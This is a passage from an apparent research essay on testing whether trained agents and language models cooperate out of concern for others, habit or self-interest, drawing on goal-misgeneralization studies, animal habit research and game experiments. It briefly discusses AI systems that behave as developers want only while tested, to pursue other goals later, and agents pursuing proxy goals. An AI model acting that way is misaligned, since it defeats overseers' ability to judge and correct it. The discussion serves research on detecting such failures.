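| Shared | Keeps all the fruit, and stays left when alone | 5 / 6.2, then 5 / 9 | Works | Environment-bound rule |
| Own apples | Stays left when alone | 5 / 9 | Works | Environment-bound rule |

The agent in the last row never raids the other patch, even when nobody else is there, and its failure harms only itself. An agent that follows win-stay, lose-shift also cooperates to its own detriment when its co-player always cooperates. An agent can therefore misgeneralize while it continues to cooperate, and not every agent that stops cooperating has misgeneralized.

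The second step is the least precise, because "briefly" has no agreed meaning and tuning may teach the agent something new instead of revealing what it could already do. If a copy learns to share in 50,000 steps and a new agent needs 5 million, the copy already had most of the skill. If the copy needed 2 million steps, it would be hard to tell how much of the skill it already had.

### Restraint that disappears with skill

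Lack of skill can also produce the good behaviour in the first place. In Tree Gridworld, Shah and colleagues' agent earns one point for each tree it chops down. The grid holds up to ten trees, and the chance of a new one appearing at each step is

max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11)),

where n is the number still standing. With nine trees left, a replacement takes three or four steps on average. With one left, it takes about 12, and with none it takes a million. The agent learns continuously and the world never resets, so it has to live with whatever it does to the forest.

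At first the agent moved at random and rarely hit a tree, so the grid usually held all ten trees. Someone who looked only at the forest would have called this sustainable. As the agent learned to chop, its reward rose, until it was felling trees even when only one to three remained. Most of the 256 copies of the world it was learning in lost every tree, and the agent then got almost no reward for a long period. Eventually it learned to leave the last few trees alone, the forest recovered, and by the end it chopped freely only when seven or more trees were standing. In other runs, where trees could not return once all of them were gone, the agent cut them all down.

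Shah and colleagues view the collapse as goal misgeneralization. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always earned more, so its experience was equally consistent with "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". The agent's own growing skill, rather than any outside change, then produced the conditions in which the two goals differ. Their classification is open to question because it assumes that the agent could quickly have been tuned to chop sustainably, when in fact the agent took a long time to learn this. But an agent in a bare landscape has almost nothing to learn from, so the slow recovery doesn't show that it lacked the ability.

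Tree Gridworld has no neighbour, so it cannot test concern for others, but it does show that early restraint may be weak evidence about an agent's goals. Some agents in Gathering may also have been peaceful because they lacked skill, since those that never learned to aim could not fight. Ngo and colleagues use the tree-chopping agent to argue that continued training doesn't remove the problem, and that it matters whether the agent is corrected before it causes unacceptable harm.

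### What it means to internalize a goal

Researchers often say that an agent has "internalized" a goal when training has worked as intended. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by behaviour, where a policy acts "as if" it were pursuing a proxy, but they also write of training an agent until it "internalizes the correct goal", which suggests something inside the network.

Ngo and colleagues define the inner version as follows: a policy plans towards an *internally represented goal* if it consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. The clearest cases are systems with separate parts for predicting an action's effects and for scoring them. PlaNet, for example, simulates many sequences of actions, estimates the total reward of each and uses these estimates to refine its plan. Most agents in cooperation experiments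 are single networks without such parts. Ngo and colleagues consider it an open question how much these networks plan implicitly, though they cite navigation agents with internal representations that help them plan routes.

The alternative is to treat a goal as a pattern in behaviour. On this view, if an agent reliably accepts losses to help its neighbour across a wide range of conditions, that is enough for it to be concerned for its neighbour. Shah and colleagues' definition fits this view, as does the definition of concern for others as a disposition that tracks another's outcome. Abel and Ho give it some indirect support. They treat goals as representations, but they also argue that a reward function gets its meaning from the preferences it expresses, so two different functions that rank behaviour identically mean the same thing. If so, how a network stores its concern matters less than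 what the concern leads it to choose.

The main argument for looking inside an agent is that tests can cover only a finite number of situations. Suppose two agents share in every orchard tried so far. One predicts how hungry its neighbour will be and shares accordingly, while the other has learned to leave fruit whenever it sees bare trees. If the neighbour is hungry because of a broken ladder rather than bare trees, the first will probably share and the second will not. If we knew how each agent chooses, we could predict this difference before testing it. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) argue similarly in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* that a rigorous account would have to specify which unintended goal a system is pursuing, and that this will take better methods for interpreting networks.

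Inferring a goal from a network's internals can also mislead. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent had an *actor* that chose the moves and a *critic* that estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates near the end wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. Anyone who took these estimates for the agent's goal would have expected it to stop at the wall, but the actor ran through the wall when it was permeable. Ngo and colleagues could reply that the critic was not a goal in their sense, because it helps to train the actor but doesn't select the moves. That seems right, but it means that a researcher must show that a representation guides behaviour before calling it a goal, which requires looking at behaviour.

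An inner goal also doesn't guarantee breadth. An agent could plan carefully to keep its neighbour fed in this one orchard and do nothing for anyone elsewhere. Ngo and colleagues treat breadth as a separate property, calling a goal *broadly scoped* if it applies to long timeframes, large scales, many kinds of task or unprecedented situations. Breadth is the property that matters when cooperation has to transfer. Evidence of an inner goal is useful because it gives a reason to expect breadth where nobody has tested for it.

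The two views come closest to conflict over an agent that behaves well only because it expects to be tested. Ngo and colleagues worry about systems that act as their developers want during training in order to pursue other goals later. Someone who identifies concern with a disposition can say that this agent never had concern, because a disposition includes what the agent would do unobserved. But this is hard to verify, because a test that the agent recognises as a test does not reveal what it would do unobserved.

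Whether an agent pursues something for its own sake is a separate question. Ngo and colleagues suggest that, read strictly, "consistently" should mean that a policy pursues a goal even when doing so serves no further purpose. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent that pursued keys in this way, although keys were only a means to reward. They rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. When they reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key, though half were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures that displayed the keys it was already carrying.

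Something similar could happen to an agent rewarded only for its own apples. It might learn to help a neighbour to avoid fights, then keep helping after fighting had become impossible. If it also adapted its help to what the neighbour needed in new surroundings, the help would be concern for others. It would also be goal misgeneralization relative to the selfish training reward. Langosco and colleagues compare their results to human evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who care more about food or love than about how many descendants they have. If that comparison holds, some of what we value in people arose in the same way as their agent's pursuit of keys.

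### Human concern depends on context too

One might object that this standard is too strict, because people's cooperation also varies with the setting, and by this standard perhaps nobody has concern for others. Ngo and colleagues mention employees who work much harder when their manager is present and politicians who behave better in public. In the human version of Clean Up, players spent less time cleaning the river when others could not track their contributions.

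The standard requires an agent's help to respond to the other's outcome, but not to be equal everywhere. Suppose a person values a friend's gain at 0.8 of their own and a stranger's at 0.2. They will give up one point to get the friend two, but not the stranger. If the stranger would gain ten, they will give up the point, because 0.2 × 10 is more than 1. Their concern for strangers is weaker, but it still responds to what is at stake. By contrast, the "stay left" agent does the same thing whether its neighbour stands to gain two apples or ten.

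Being watched can change how much someone helps without being the only reason they help. The Clean Up players did most of their cleaning even when they were anonymous. Testing whether they cleaned for the others' sake would require varying how much the others depended on the cleaning while keeping the player's own reward fixed.

The objection does show that concern shouldn't be treated as all or nothing. People overlook unfamiliar or distant needs, and we don't usually conclude that they care about nobody. Ngo and colleagues argue that human goals often extend well beyond the settings in which they formed, but their example is approval, which people first sought from local peers and now also seek from strangers on social media. That example is weak evidence that concern extends in the same way.

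Suppose an agent shares with every co-player it trained with, in any orchard and whenever the benefit justifies what it gives up, but gives nothing to a newcomer. It has concern for its old partners, since its help follows their needs in every setting. We would probably call a person who behaved this way loyal to their friends and cold to everyone else. If the agent's designers rewarded it for sharing with whoever was next door, and brief tuning would extend its help to newcomers, then its treatment of newcomers is goal misgeneralization.

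## Tests that separate concern for others from habit

An agent that keeps helping when helping requires a greater sacrifice may care about the result, or it may be unable to stop. Mao and colleagues increased this sacrifice to test why their trained agents helped, but could not rule out that the agents were merely inflexible.

### Fetching fruit across a desert

The simulated world has a tall agent, a short agent, and red and yellow fruit that grows on trees and shrubs. The tall agent can pick from both trees and shrubs but can't tell the colours apart, and any fruit gives it the same reward. The short agent can digest only yellow fruit. It can't reach into trees or distinguish them from shrubs, and only 30% of its attempts to pick from a shrub succeed. The tall agent can therefore feed itself, while the short agent needs its partner to get fruit down from the trees.

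Mao and colleagues counted a helping event when the short agent tried and failed to pick a yellow fruit, the tall agent then picked it and dropped it, and the short agent then picked it up and ate it. The failed attempt lets the tall agent learn which fruit its partner wants.

To make helping require a sacrifice, the test puts the yellow fruit at the top of the map and the red fruit at the bottom, with a desert in between where nothing grows. A tall agent that has been living on red fruit must cross the desert to help, and the wider the desert, the longer it goes without food.

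The tall agent's training reward at each step was

r′_tall = r_tall − β max(r̃_tall − r̃_short, 0),

where r_tall is the reward for fruit it eats in that step. The terms with a tilde are running totals of each agent's recent rewards, which fade by 2.5% per step: r̃(t) = 0.975 r̃(t−1) + r(t). The tall agent therefore loses reward whenever it has recently done better than its partner, in proportion to the gap. This motive is called *advantageous inequity aversion*, a dislike of being better off than someone else.

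Mao and colleagues trained three tall agents, A, B and C, with β set to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Each trained with a short agent that earned reward only for its own fruit. The training deserts had widths of 0, 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 15, and the test deserts had widths of 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 20. Most test widths fell between training widths, while 16, 18 and 20 were larger than any the agents had trained on. Learning was frozen during these tests, so the agents could adjust to a new width only through their memory.

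As the desert widened, agent A consistently helped more than agent B, and agent C stopped helping. The test therefore detected a difference that the experimenters had built into the agents, which is some evidence that it measures what it should. But there was only one agent for each value of β, so chance in training could account for some of the difference.

The values of β are also hard to interpret. Because the running total fades slowly, eating one fruit adds 1 + 0.975 + 0.975² + …, a total of 40, to the gaps over later steps. As long as the tall agent stays ahead, a fruit worth 1 point leads to 40β points in later penalties, which is 10 points even for agent C. Discounting future rewards would reduce this figure. Taken literally, the formula gave all three agents a reason to stop eating while they were ahead, since eating less closes the gap without helping the short agent. Agent C may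 have stopped helping because it closed the gap by eating less, or because it never learned what its reward favoured. Its behaviour therefore doesn't show that its reward gave the partner little weight.

An agent can also help less often while remaining just as willing to help. Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps and an agent always helps, returning to its own patch after each delivery. If each delivery takes 20 steps plus any desert crossings, the agent makes 50 deliveries when there is no desert but only 16 when the desert is 20 steps wide. The share of opportunities an agent takes would be a better measure than the number of deliveries. The tall agent can also digest yellow fruit, so it could avoid most of the extra travel by crossing once and staying.

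### What persistence can mean

Animal researchers also measure motivation by increasing the effort a reward requires. In a progressive-ratio experiment, an animal might have to respond 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 32 times for each successive reward, and the point at which it gives up shows how much it wants the reward. This measures how strong a motive is but doesn't identify the motive, since an agent that helps for a large private reward will also cross a wide desert to do so.

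Habits can also persist after their reward loses its value. In a typical devaluation experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food, the experimenters make the food unappealing, and the rat then gets another chance to press. In one such study, rats that had earned food for 100 presses pressed less after the change, but rats that had earned it for 500 pressed as much as rats whose food was still appealing. Dickinson, in *Actions and habits* (1985), argued that such habits form because a well-practised animal responds so steadily that it no longer experiences any correlation between how much it responds and how much reward it gets, rather than because of the amount of training itself.

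Mao and colleagues treat persistence as a sign of moral motivation, while in Dickinson's field it is the classic sign of habit. Distinguishing what each test changes partly resolves the conflict. Widening the desert makes helping harder without changing the value of its result, whereas a devaluation test makes the result worthless. For an agent concerned about its partner, the result that matters is the partner's meal, so the test has to make that meal worthless to the partner.

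The table shows what each explanation predicts, assuming that the short agent usually repays its helper with fruit. This assumption makes self-interest a possible explanation for the help.

| Change | Concern for others | Instrumental cooperation | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The desert widens | Helps until the cost outweighs the partner's benefit | Helps until the cost outweighs the repayment | Keeps helping |
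| The short agent stops repaying | Keeps helping | Stops | Keeps helping |
| The short agent no longer needs help, but still repays it | Stops | Keeps helping | Keeps helping |
| The short agent is gone | Stops | Stops | Keeps fetching fruit |

Widening the desert enough can expose a habit, but it can't distinguish concern from self-interest, because a concerned agent and a self-interested one both eventually stop helping. If the agent keeps helping after the repayment stops, self-interest is ruled out. The most informative change is to end the partner's need while still repaying the agent, because only a concerned agent then stops helping.

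*Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (Jiang, Gu et al., 2026) reports something close to a devaluation test on mice. Pairs of mice had learned to poke their noses into two ports within 0.75 seconds of each other, which gave them both water. When one mouse had drunk freely beforehand, it poked much less, and neither mouse could earn its reward. The mouse was evidently not poking out of habit, and its partner's thirst did not keep it poking. This doesn't show that mice are indifferent to each other, because the mouse may not have known that its partner was thirsty.

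### Does a neutral task settle the matter?

Mao and colleagues knew that an inflexible agent could pass their test, so they proposed a second criterion. The agent must also respond normally when a morally neutral task requires more effort. If it abandons a neutral errand as the distance grows but keeps crossing the same desert to help, it is not simply insensitive to effort.

"Doing the Right Thing for the Right Reason" did not compare the tall agent's behavior with and without the short agent, and says that its results cannot yet support any conclusion about the agents' moral cognition. With the short agent removed, everything the tall agent did would be morally neutral, but the paper calls it unlikely that the agents would understand the difference and act accordingly. Dickinson's account of habit gives some reason to believe this prediction. In training, the tall agent experienced many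 different costs of helping, but it always had a partner, so it never learned what happens when fetching fruit helps nobody.

Even if an agent met the second criterion, its helping could still be a habit. Dickinson points out that the same activity can be a purposive action or a habit, depending on how the animal was trained. An agent might therefore weigh the drawbacks carefully when it runs errands but help its partner automatically.

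The choice of errand is also a problem. Suppose delivering a fruit to the partner adds 6 points to an agent's training reward, carrying a stone to a marker adds 2, and crossing the desert subtracts 4. An agent that maximizes reward will deliver the fruit and leave the stone, so it meets both criteria. If the stone is worth 10 points, the agent will accept a larger penalty to carry the stone than to deliver the fruit, although its attitude to its partner is the same. The second criterion can exclude general inflexibility, but the comparison of persistence depends on how much reward the experimenters gave for each task.

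### Removing or reversing the need

A more direct test is to change whether the short agent needs help. It could be absent, able to reach the trees itself, or already full. If the tall agent stops fetching fruit in all three cases but helps again when the need returns, a fixed routine cannot explain its behaviour. Self-interest could still explain it unless the experimenter has also ruled out repayment.

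Reversing the short agent's needs requires more care. If it can now digest only red fruit, it will start reaching for red fruit, and a tall agent that brings whatever its partner reaches for will seem to have understood the change. To separate this rule from concern, the experimenter could script the short agent to keep reaching for fruit that makes it lose reward. An agent following the rule would keep delivering it, while one that tracked its partner's welfare would stop.

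This works only if the tall agent can detect the harm. In the fruit world it probably can, because Mao and colleagues chose their running totals so that agents could observe both players' recent rewards at every step. An experimenter could leave the world unchanged and falsify the tall agent's readings of these totals. If it helps more when its partner's reading falls, it isn't responding only to its partner's movements. The same method can separate concern from inequity aversion. The inequity penalty depends only on the gap, so raising the tall agent's own reading by one point should have the same effect as lowering its partner's by one. An agent that cares about how its partner is doing rather than who is ahead should respond mainly to the partner's reading.

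Passing such a test is stronger evidence than failing it. A tall agent that keeps fetching fruit after its partner is gone may be following a habit, or it may not have noticed the absence. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) describes experiments that can help distinguish these explanations, including tests of whether an agent uses its memory. The analyst changes the environment and observes the agent's response, without any information from whoever trained it. If the tall agent reacts to its partner's absence in other ways, such as no longer waiting near the trees, then it has noticed, and habit becomes the better explanation for the useless deliveries.

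Including episodes without a partner in training would make the partner's absence familiar to the agent, but it would also weaken the test. The agent could learn the rule "fetch fruit only when another agent is in view" and pass without any concern for its partner. The experimenter would then need a different change that was not in training, such as a partner that is present but full.

### Players who do not know that anyone else is there

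Economists who study human cooperation have a similar problem. In a public-goods game, each player decides how many coins to contribute to a group project, and each contributed coin pays a fixed return to every player. With three players and a return of 0.4, contributing a coin costs the contributor 0.6 coins but produces 1.2 for the group. A selfish player who understood the rules would contribute nothing. People usually start by contributing about half their coins and give less as the rounds go on. A common interpretation is that they start out generous and are then disappointed by others' selfishness.

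*Prosocial preferences do not explain human cooperation in public-goods games* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2012) tested whether the pattern requires any generosity. The experimenters told some participants that they were putting coins into a virtual "black box" that gave uncertain returns. These participants were actually playing a public-goods game with each other under the usual rules. They could learn from their own earnings but did not know that their coins benefited anyone.

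Contributions were much the same as in the ordinary game, starting at around 40–50% in both versions and falling to about 15% by the sixteenth and final round, when about 4% of players still contributed everything. When Burton-Chellew and West gave players more information about how contributions benefited others, contributions fell. They argue that one can reject self-interest as an explanation only by assuming that players understood the ordinary game perfectly and that the similarity between the two versions was a coincidence. They do not claim that the similarity proves players were selfish.

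A later study, *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2022), used computer programs as each player's hidden partners. The programs contributed a random number of coins from 0 to 20. With three players and a return of 0.4, people contributed an average of 4.7 coins in the final round, compared with 3.0 when the hidden partners were human. The difference was not statistically significant. With a return of 0.8, people were still contributing about half their coins after 16 rounds, whether their partners were programs or humans. An observer would probably have taken this for stable cooperation, even though none of these players knew that they could help anyone.

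The explanation is that a return of 0.8 makes it hard to learn that contributing is a mistake. Contributing all 20 coins instead of none costs a player only 4 coins, while the two partners' choices can change the player's income by up to 32. The same thing happened in groups of twelve with a return of 0.4. People did learn eventually: in games lasting 40 rounds, final contributions fell to about 6 coins with the higher return and 5 in the larger groups. This resembles Dickinson's finding that habits form more easily when reward depends only weakly on what the animal does, since in both cases behaviour persists because its consequences are hard to detect.

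Others dispute what this means for human nature. Camerer (2013), in *Experimental, cultural, and neural evidence of deliberate prosociality*, replied that evidence from other experimental treatments, different cultures and the brain supports the view that people are prosocial rather than mistaken. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, let people play only after they had correctly answered a quiz about the game. By their measure, just 2.5–4% of players still misunderstood it.

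Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, pointed out that 74% of the players in one of those studies still failed a different question, which tested whether they understood that the contribution that earns a player the most doesn't depend on what others contribute. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, objected that players also contributed substantially when their partners were computers. Wang and colleagues, in *Reply to Strømland et al.*, responded that experimenters should minimize confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation. That is good advice for future experiments, but it doesn't show how much of the cooperation already observed came from confusion.

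Burton-Chellew and West also describe "public-delight" games, in which each coin a player contributes returns more than one coin to that player and also benefits everyone else. Selfish and generous players should both contribute everything, but many people start by holding coins back and increase their contributions only moderately. Neither motive explains this, so some of their choices must be mistakes. In the ordinary game, where the selfish choice is to give nothing, any such mistake looks like generosity.

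Telling players that their partners are computers is a weaker control, because they may feel inclined to help even a computer. *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma* suggests using a roulette wheel as the opponent instead. The black box avoids the problem by giving players no reason to think about a partner.

The same kind of control is possible with trained agents. An experimenter could replace the co-player with a mechanical process that makes the same moves in the same circumstances but receives no reward. If the agent's training reward counts only its own apples, it receives the same observations and rewards as before, so it should learn to cooperate just as well. Its training therefore gives it no reason to care whether anyone benefits. The lone agent in Harvest is a simple example of restraint without a social motive.

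The comparison is more useful when the reward is other-regarding. The experimenter could train one group of agents with that reward and real co-players, and another group beside the machine with a reward for their own apples only. Any cooperative behaviour that appears in both groups can arise without the other-regarding term, so it is not good evidence of concern. Swapping in the machine only after training would be less informative, because even an agent with real concern could not detect the swap if the machine looked and moved exactly like the old partner.

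### Looking for the other's reward inside the network

Researchers can also look inside an agent's network for signs that it tracks how others are doing. They often train a *probe*, a small model that predicts a quantity, such as the co-player's reward, from the network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the network contains that information, but the policy may not use it. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore recommends removing the information and observing what the system does. With several players, the experimenter must also rerun the rest of the game, because one changed action affects every later decision.

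*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the approach to a single agent that moves boxes. The study identified representations that the agent appeared to use to plan its own route and the boxes' routes, then altered them to make the agent form and carry out a different plan. In the network's third layer, this worked 98.8% of the time for the agent's route and 80.6% for the boxes' routes, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% with randomly initialized probes. The large difference is good evidence that the representations guide behaviour.

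Jiang and colleagues trained pairs of agents to cooperate on a version of their mouse task that rewarded both agents if they poked within two steps of each other. The ports could move from trial to trial, so an agent could not rely on timing alone. When the researchers removed the partner from each agent's observations, successful trials fell substantially. The same change made no difference to agents that had learned to poke independently.

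Some units in the network responded when the agent was near its port but should hold back because its partner was still far away. Others responded when both were close and it was time to proceed. Removing the "proceed" units reduced the number of pokes by 73%. Removing the "hold" units barely changed that number but caused more pokes to be out of sync with the partner's. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units had little effect.

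This rules out a routine that ignores the partner, but not self-interest, because an agent needed to know where its partner was to get its own reward. Its estimate of future reward also rose when its partner poked, but only if the agent was within two steps of its own port. The agent may have been anticipating its own reward or its partner's, and because the reward is shared, as in Overcooked, the estimate doesn't show which.

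Another approach is to build a network that is easier to interpret. In a *concept bottleneck*, the network estimates quantities that people can name, such as a teammate's position, and chooses an action from those estimates. *Concept-based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) develops a method of this kind that can distinguish agents that really coordinate from those that exploit the reward in some other way, and can also identify "lazy" agents. *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu and Chen, 2025) uses cooperation concepts to make it clearer how a learning method divides credit among team members. Neither method tests for concern for others, because an agent can coordinate well purely for its own reward.

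Measures of influence have the same limitation. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes pursuers that learned to catch prey moving twice as fast as they did. By watching each other's positions, they exchanged up to 0.375 bits of information per step on average, compared with at most 0.15 for other methods. This shows that the pursuers' behaviour depended on their teammates, but not that they cared about them, since a hunter also watches its prey closely.

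A test of concern would need a game in which the co-player's reward can change while the agent's own stays the same. During an episode, researchers would find the representation of the co-player's reward in the agent's network and alter it so that the co-player seemed to be doing badly. If the agent then helped more, neither a fixed routine nor a response to visible cues would explain the change, because everything the agent could see would be the same. Altering random parts of the network by the same amount would show whether any disturbance makes the agent help more.

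Self-interest could still explain the helping if helping hungry co-players had increased the agent's own reward during training, for example by preventing fights. The researchers would therefore need to know how helping affected the agent's reward in training as well as in the test. None of the studies discussed here has altered a representation of another agent's reward in a game where the two agents' rewards can differ. Mao and colleagues' fruit world would suit such an experiment, since the two agents eat separately and the short one has no obvious way to reward or punish the tall one.

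## Language models trained to cooperate in games

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and it learns a lot about fairness, promises and helping people from that text. The agents in Harvest could learn only from apples, walls and rivals. If researchers reward a language model for cooperating, it might connect the reward to a concept of cooperation it already has, and that concept could still apply where a rule about patches or turns would fail. Because the model can read the rules of each new game, researchers can also test it in a different social dilemma without further training.

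### From the Prisoner's Dilemma to other games

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, took a small Google model, Gemma2-2b-it, and *fine-tuned* it (trained it further) on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Two cooperators got 3 points each per round and two defectors got 1 each. A player that defected against a cooperator got 4 and left the cooperator with 0. The co-player either followed tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's previous move, or was another model that was also learning. Different copies of the model trained on different rewards:

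- the selfish reward was the model's own points;
- the utilitarian reward was both players' points added together;
- the deontological reward was a penalty for defecting against a co-player that had cooperated in the previous round.

The utilitarian reward includes the co-player's payoff, which corresponds to setting w to 1 in the orchard example. The deontological reward has no term for what the co-player receives, so it penalises the same forbidden move equally whether the co-player loses one point or a hundred.

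Behavior in the training game doesn't show what either moral reward teaches. Cooperating raises the two players' total from 4 points to 6 against a cooperator, and from 2 to 4 against a defector. Because cooperating adds 2 points whatever the co-player does in that round, a model that works out how to raise the total will behave just like one that always picks the cooperative move. A model can likewise avoid every deontological penalty either by always cooperating or by playing tit-for-tat.

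Tennant and colleagues then tested the models in four other two-player, two-move games. Some of the strategies carried over. Models trained on the deontological penalty kept to its norm particularly well, which makes sense because the norm depends only on moves, not payoffs. The utilitarian model was less adaptable and cooperated even in a game where the players do best if both defect.

Whether that was a mistake depends on how likely the co-player was to cooperate. In an invented example, both players get 4 if they both defect, 1 if they both cooperate, and nothing if their moves differ. If the co-player cooperates with probability p, cooperating gives an expected combined payoff of 2p and defecting gives 8(1 − p), so cooperating is better only when p is above 0.8. Unless the model had reason to be that confident that the co-player would cooperate, it had learned to choose the cooperative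 move rather than to increase the combined payoff.

The model might even have learned to prefer the name of a move. In training, the prompt called the two moves "action1" and "action2", and always choosing the same name could earn a good reward, just as always running right did in CoinRun. Tennant and colleagues therefore also tested the models with new names, "action3" and "action4". Fine-tuning had evidently tied some of the behaviour to a name, because selfish models appeared moral when the researchers instead kept the old names and swapped their meanings. The models presumably still chose the name that used to mean defection.

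When a prompt gave no payoffs, the models chose almost at random, so they did not prefer one name in every context. A preference for whichever move comes first could persist after the names change, and Tennant and colleagues also reordered the payoff table to look for such effects.

### Were the test games too similar?

An and Du (2026) object in *MoralReason* that the test games were so similar to the training game, and the training so long, that it is hard to conclude that the models generalized. This is a good reason to discount the successes but not the utilitarian model's failure, because failing in a game that closely resembles the training game is more worrying than failing in a very different one.

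An and Du looked for broader evidence in 680 moral scenarios, chosen because human annotators had disagreed about them. Each scenario had two possible actions. They prompted Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model, to reason as a utilitarian, a deontologist or a virtue ethicist and pick an action. They then used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, Qwen-3-4B, to reason and choose in the same way, and tested it on new scenarios. Its alignment score, measured from 0 to 1, rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology.

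These gains are hard to translate into changed choices. If s_f measures how often the model picks the actions that framework f endorses, the alignment score is

exp(s_f/τ) / Σ_g exp(s_g/τ),

where the sum runs over all three frameworks and τ sets how much the score magnifies differences between them. With τ = 0.1, for example, a model that scores 0.7 on every framework has an alignment score of 0.33 for each. If its deontological s then rises to 0.9 while the others stay the same, its alignment score jumps to 0.79.

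A model's preference for one answer position could affect these results too. The first of the two actions agreed with deontology in 74.7% of the test scenarios and with utilitarianism in 58.5%. If the prompts always listed the actions in that order, a model that always picked the first one would agree with each theory at those rates, so the shortcut would help much less with utilitarianism. The scenarios also have no payoffs for the model itself, so they don't test whether it would give anything up for someone else.

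### Why public goods games might teach more

*Pedagogical Games*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports much wider transfer. A language model fine-tuned only on numerical games, with moral rewards but no moral language, took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in interactive environments whose content was unrelated to those games. This happened only when the model trained on repeated public goods games, not on pairwise reciprocity games, in which two players respond to each other. The complexity of the environment also had to match the model's capability.

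Learned cooperation may fail to transfer because a model can do well in a pairwise game by following a rule about its partner's last move. In a public goods game, a contribution benefits everyone, including players who gave nothing, so a contributor cannot reward one player and punish another. In a new environment, harm often falls on someone who has not yet done anything to the agent, so the rule "treat others as they last treated you" gives no guidance. A rule such as "don't gain at the group's expense" would still apply.

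That explanation is incomplete, because a fixed rule can also solve a public goods game. In the earlier three-player example with a return of 0.4, always contributing maximizes the group's total. If the return were 0.3, each coin contributed would produce only 0.9 coins, making the group poorer. A model trained on both versions would have to base its choices on their consequences, while one trained only on the first could learn to give everything. Comparing the two kinds of training would help show whether the number of players matters or only the variety of payoffs.

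A model might also take fewer harmful actions because it has become more passive. Counting helpful actions as well as harmful ones would reveal this. Comparing the model with copies trained on the same games with a selfish reward would show how much of the effect depends on the moral reward.

Other work also suggests that what a model learns depends on more than the type of game. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, took agents through a series of increasingly complex games before testing them in a repeated public goods game with punishment, and found that this preparation reduced their payoffs by 27.4%. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) includes a game in which a group succeeds if its contributions reach a threshold. With one training method, groups of Qwen3-4B agents always succeeded but hit the threshold exactly only 18.2%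 of the time, while another method achieved 99% on both measures. Agents that contribute too much can therefore succeed as often as agents that coordinate their contributions. These figures come from three runs, and the 18.2% rate varied widely between them.

### Teaching a model a utility function

Researchers can show a model how an agent with particular preferences would reason, instead of rewarding its moves. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. Before fine-tuning it, they tested it in a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player moves after seeing the other's choice. It cooperated 97% of the time when moving first and 98% after the other player had cooperated, compared with 30% and 31% for people in an earlier experiment. Its choices hardly changed with the payoffs, and Lu and colleagues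 suggest that it may have been following a fixed rule, "cooperate when possible". It still cooperated often when told to be purely self-interested.

They then fine-tuned two versions on 400 worked examples each, all from this one type of game. The "rational" version learned from an agent that maximizes its own expected payoff. The "moral" version learned from an agent that maximizes

½ × (own payoff, given what others are likely to do) + ½ × (own payoff if the other player used the same strategy).

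The second half of the formula is Kantian in the sense that it depends on what would happen if everyone acted this way. But the formula has no term for the co-player's payoff, so an agent that followed it perfectly would still lack concern for others as defined here.

The moral version did respond to payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players always cooperate, each gets R. If both cooperate when moving first but exploit the other when moving second, each averages (T + S)/2, where T is the exploiter's payoff and S the victim's. With T = 90 and S = 10, that average is 50, so the Kantian half of the formula favours cooperation only when R is above 50. The moral version repaid cooperation only 32% of the time when R was 45, but always did so when R was 55 or more.

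The rational version's selfishness did not carry over reliably to other games. In the trust game, one player can invest money, and the other then decides whether to return some of it. The second player always earns more by keeping everything, but the rational version returned money 55% of the time. It did so about 77% of the time when keeping everything was worth 90 points, and about 33% of the time when it was worth 80. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 100 points, and both get only 10 if the other refuses. The rational version always refused offers of 15, so it got 5 points fewer than it would have by accepting. It had learned to defect as the second player in a Prisoner's Dilemma without learning to maximize its own payoff in general.

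Some of GPT-4o's original behaviour may have survived the fine-tuning. Suppose the second player in the trust game dislikes being ahead and subtracts β times the gap from its own payoff. When keeping the money gives it 90, the investor is left with 10, so keeping is worth 90 − 80β. When keeping gives it 80, the investor is left with 20, so keeping is worth 80 − 60β. Keeping 90 is therefore less attractive than keeping 80 if β is above 0.5. Lu and colleagues estimated β at 0.61 for untuned GPT-4o, but at only 0.22 for the rational version across all the games, so this can be only part of the explanation.

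In their pricing experiment, two firms set prices repeatedly, and the moral version charged the least of the three models. When the prompt emphasised competition, it charged well below the Nash price, at which neither firm can gain by changing its own price alone. The formula it was trained on should have led to higher prices, because if both firms always charge the same price, each earns most at the monopoly price. The model may have applied a more familiar idea of morality, in which a decent firm doesn't overcharge its customers. If so, the broad concept it learned in pretraining (the original training on text) differed from the one in the training examples.

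### Training that removes cooperation

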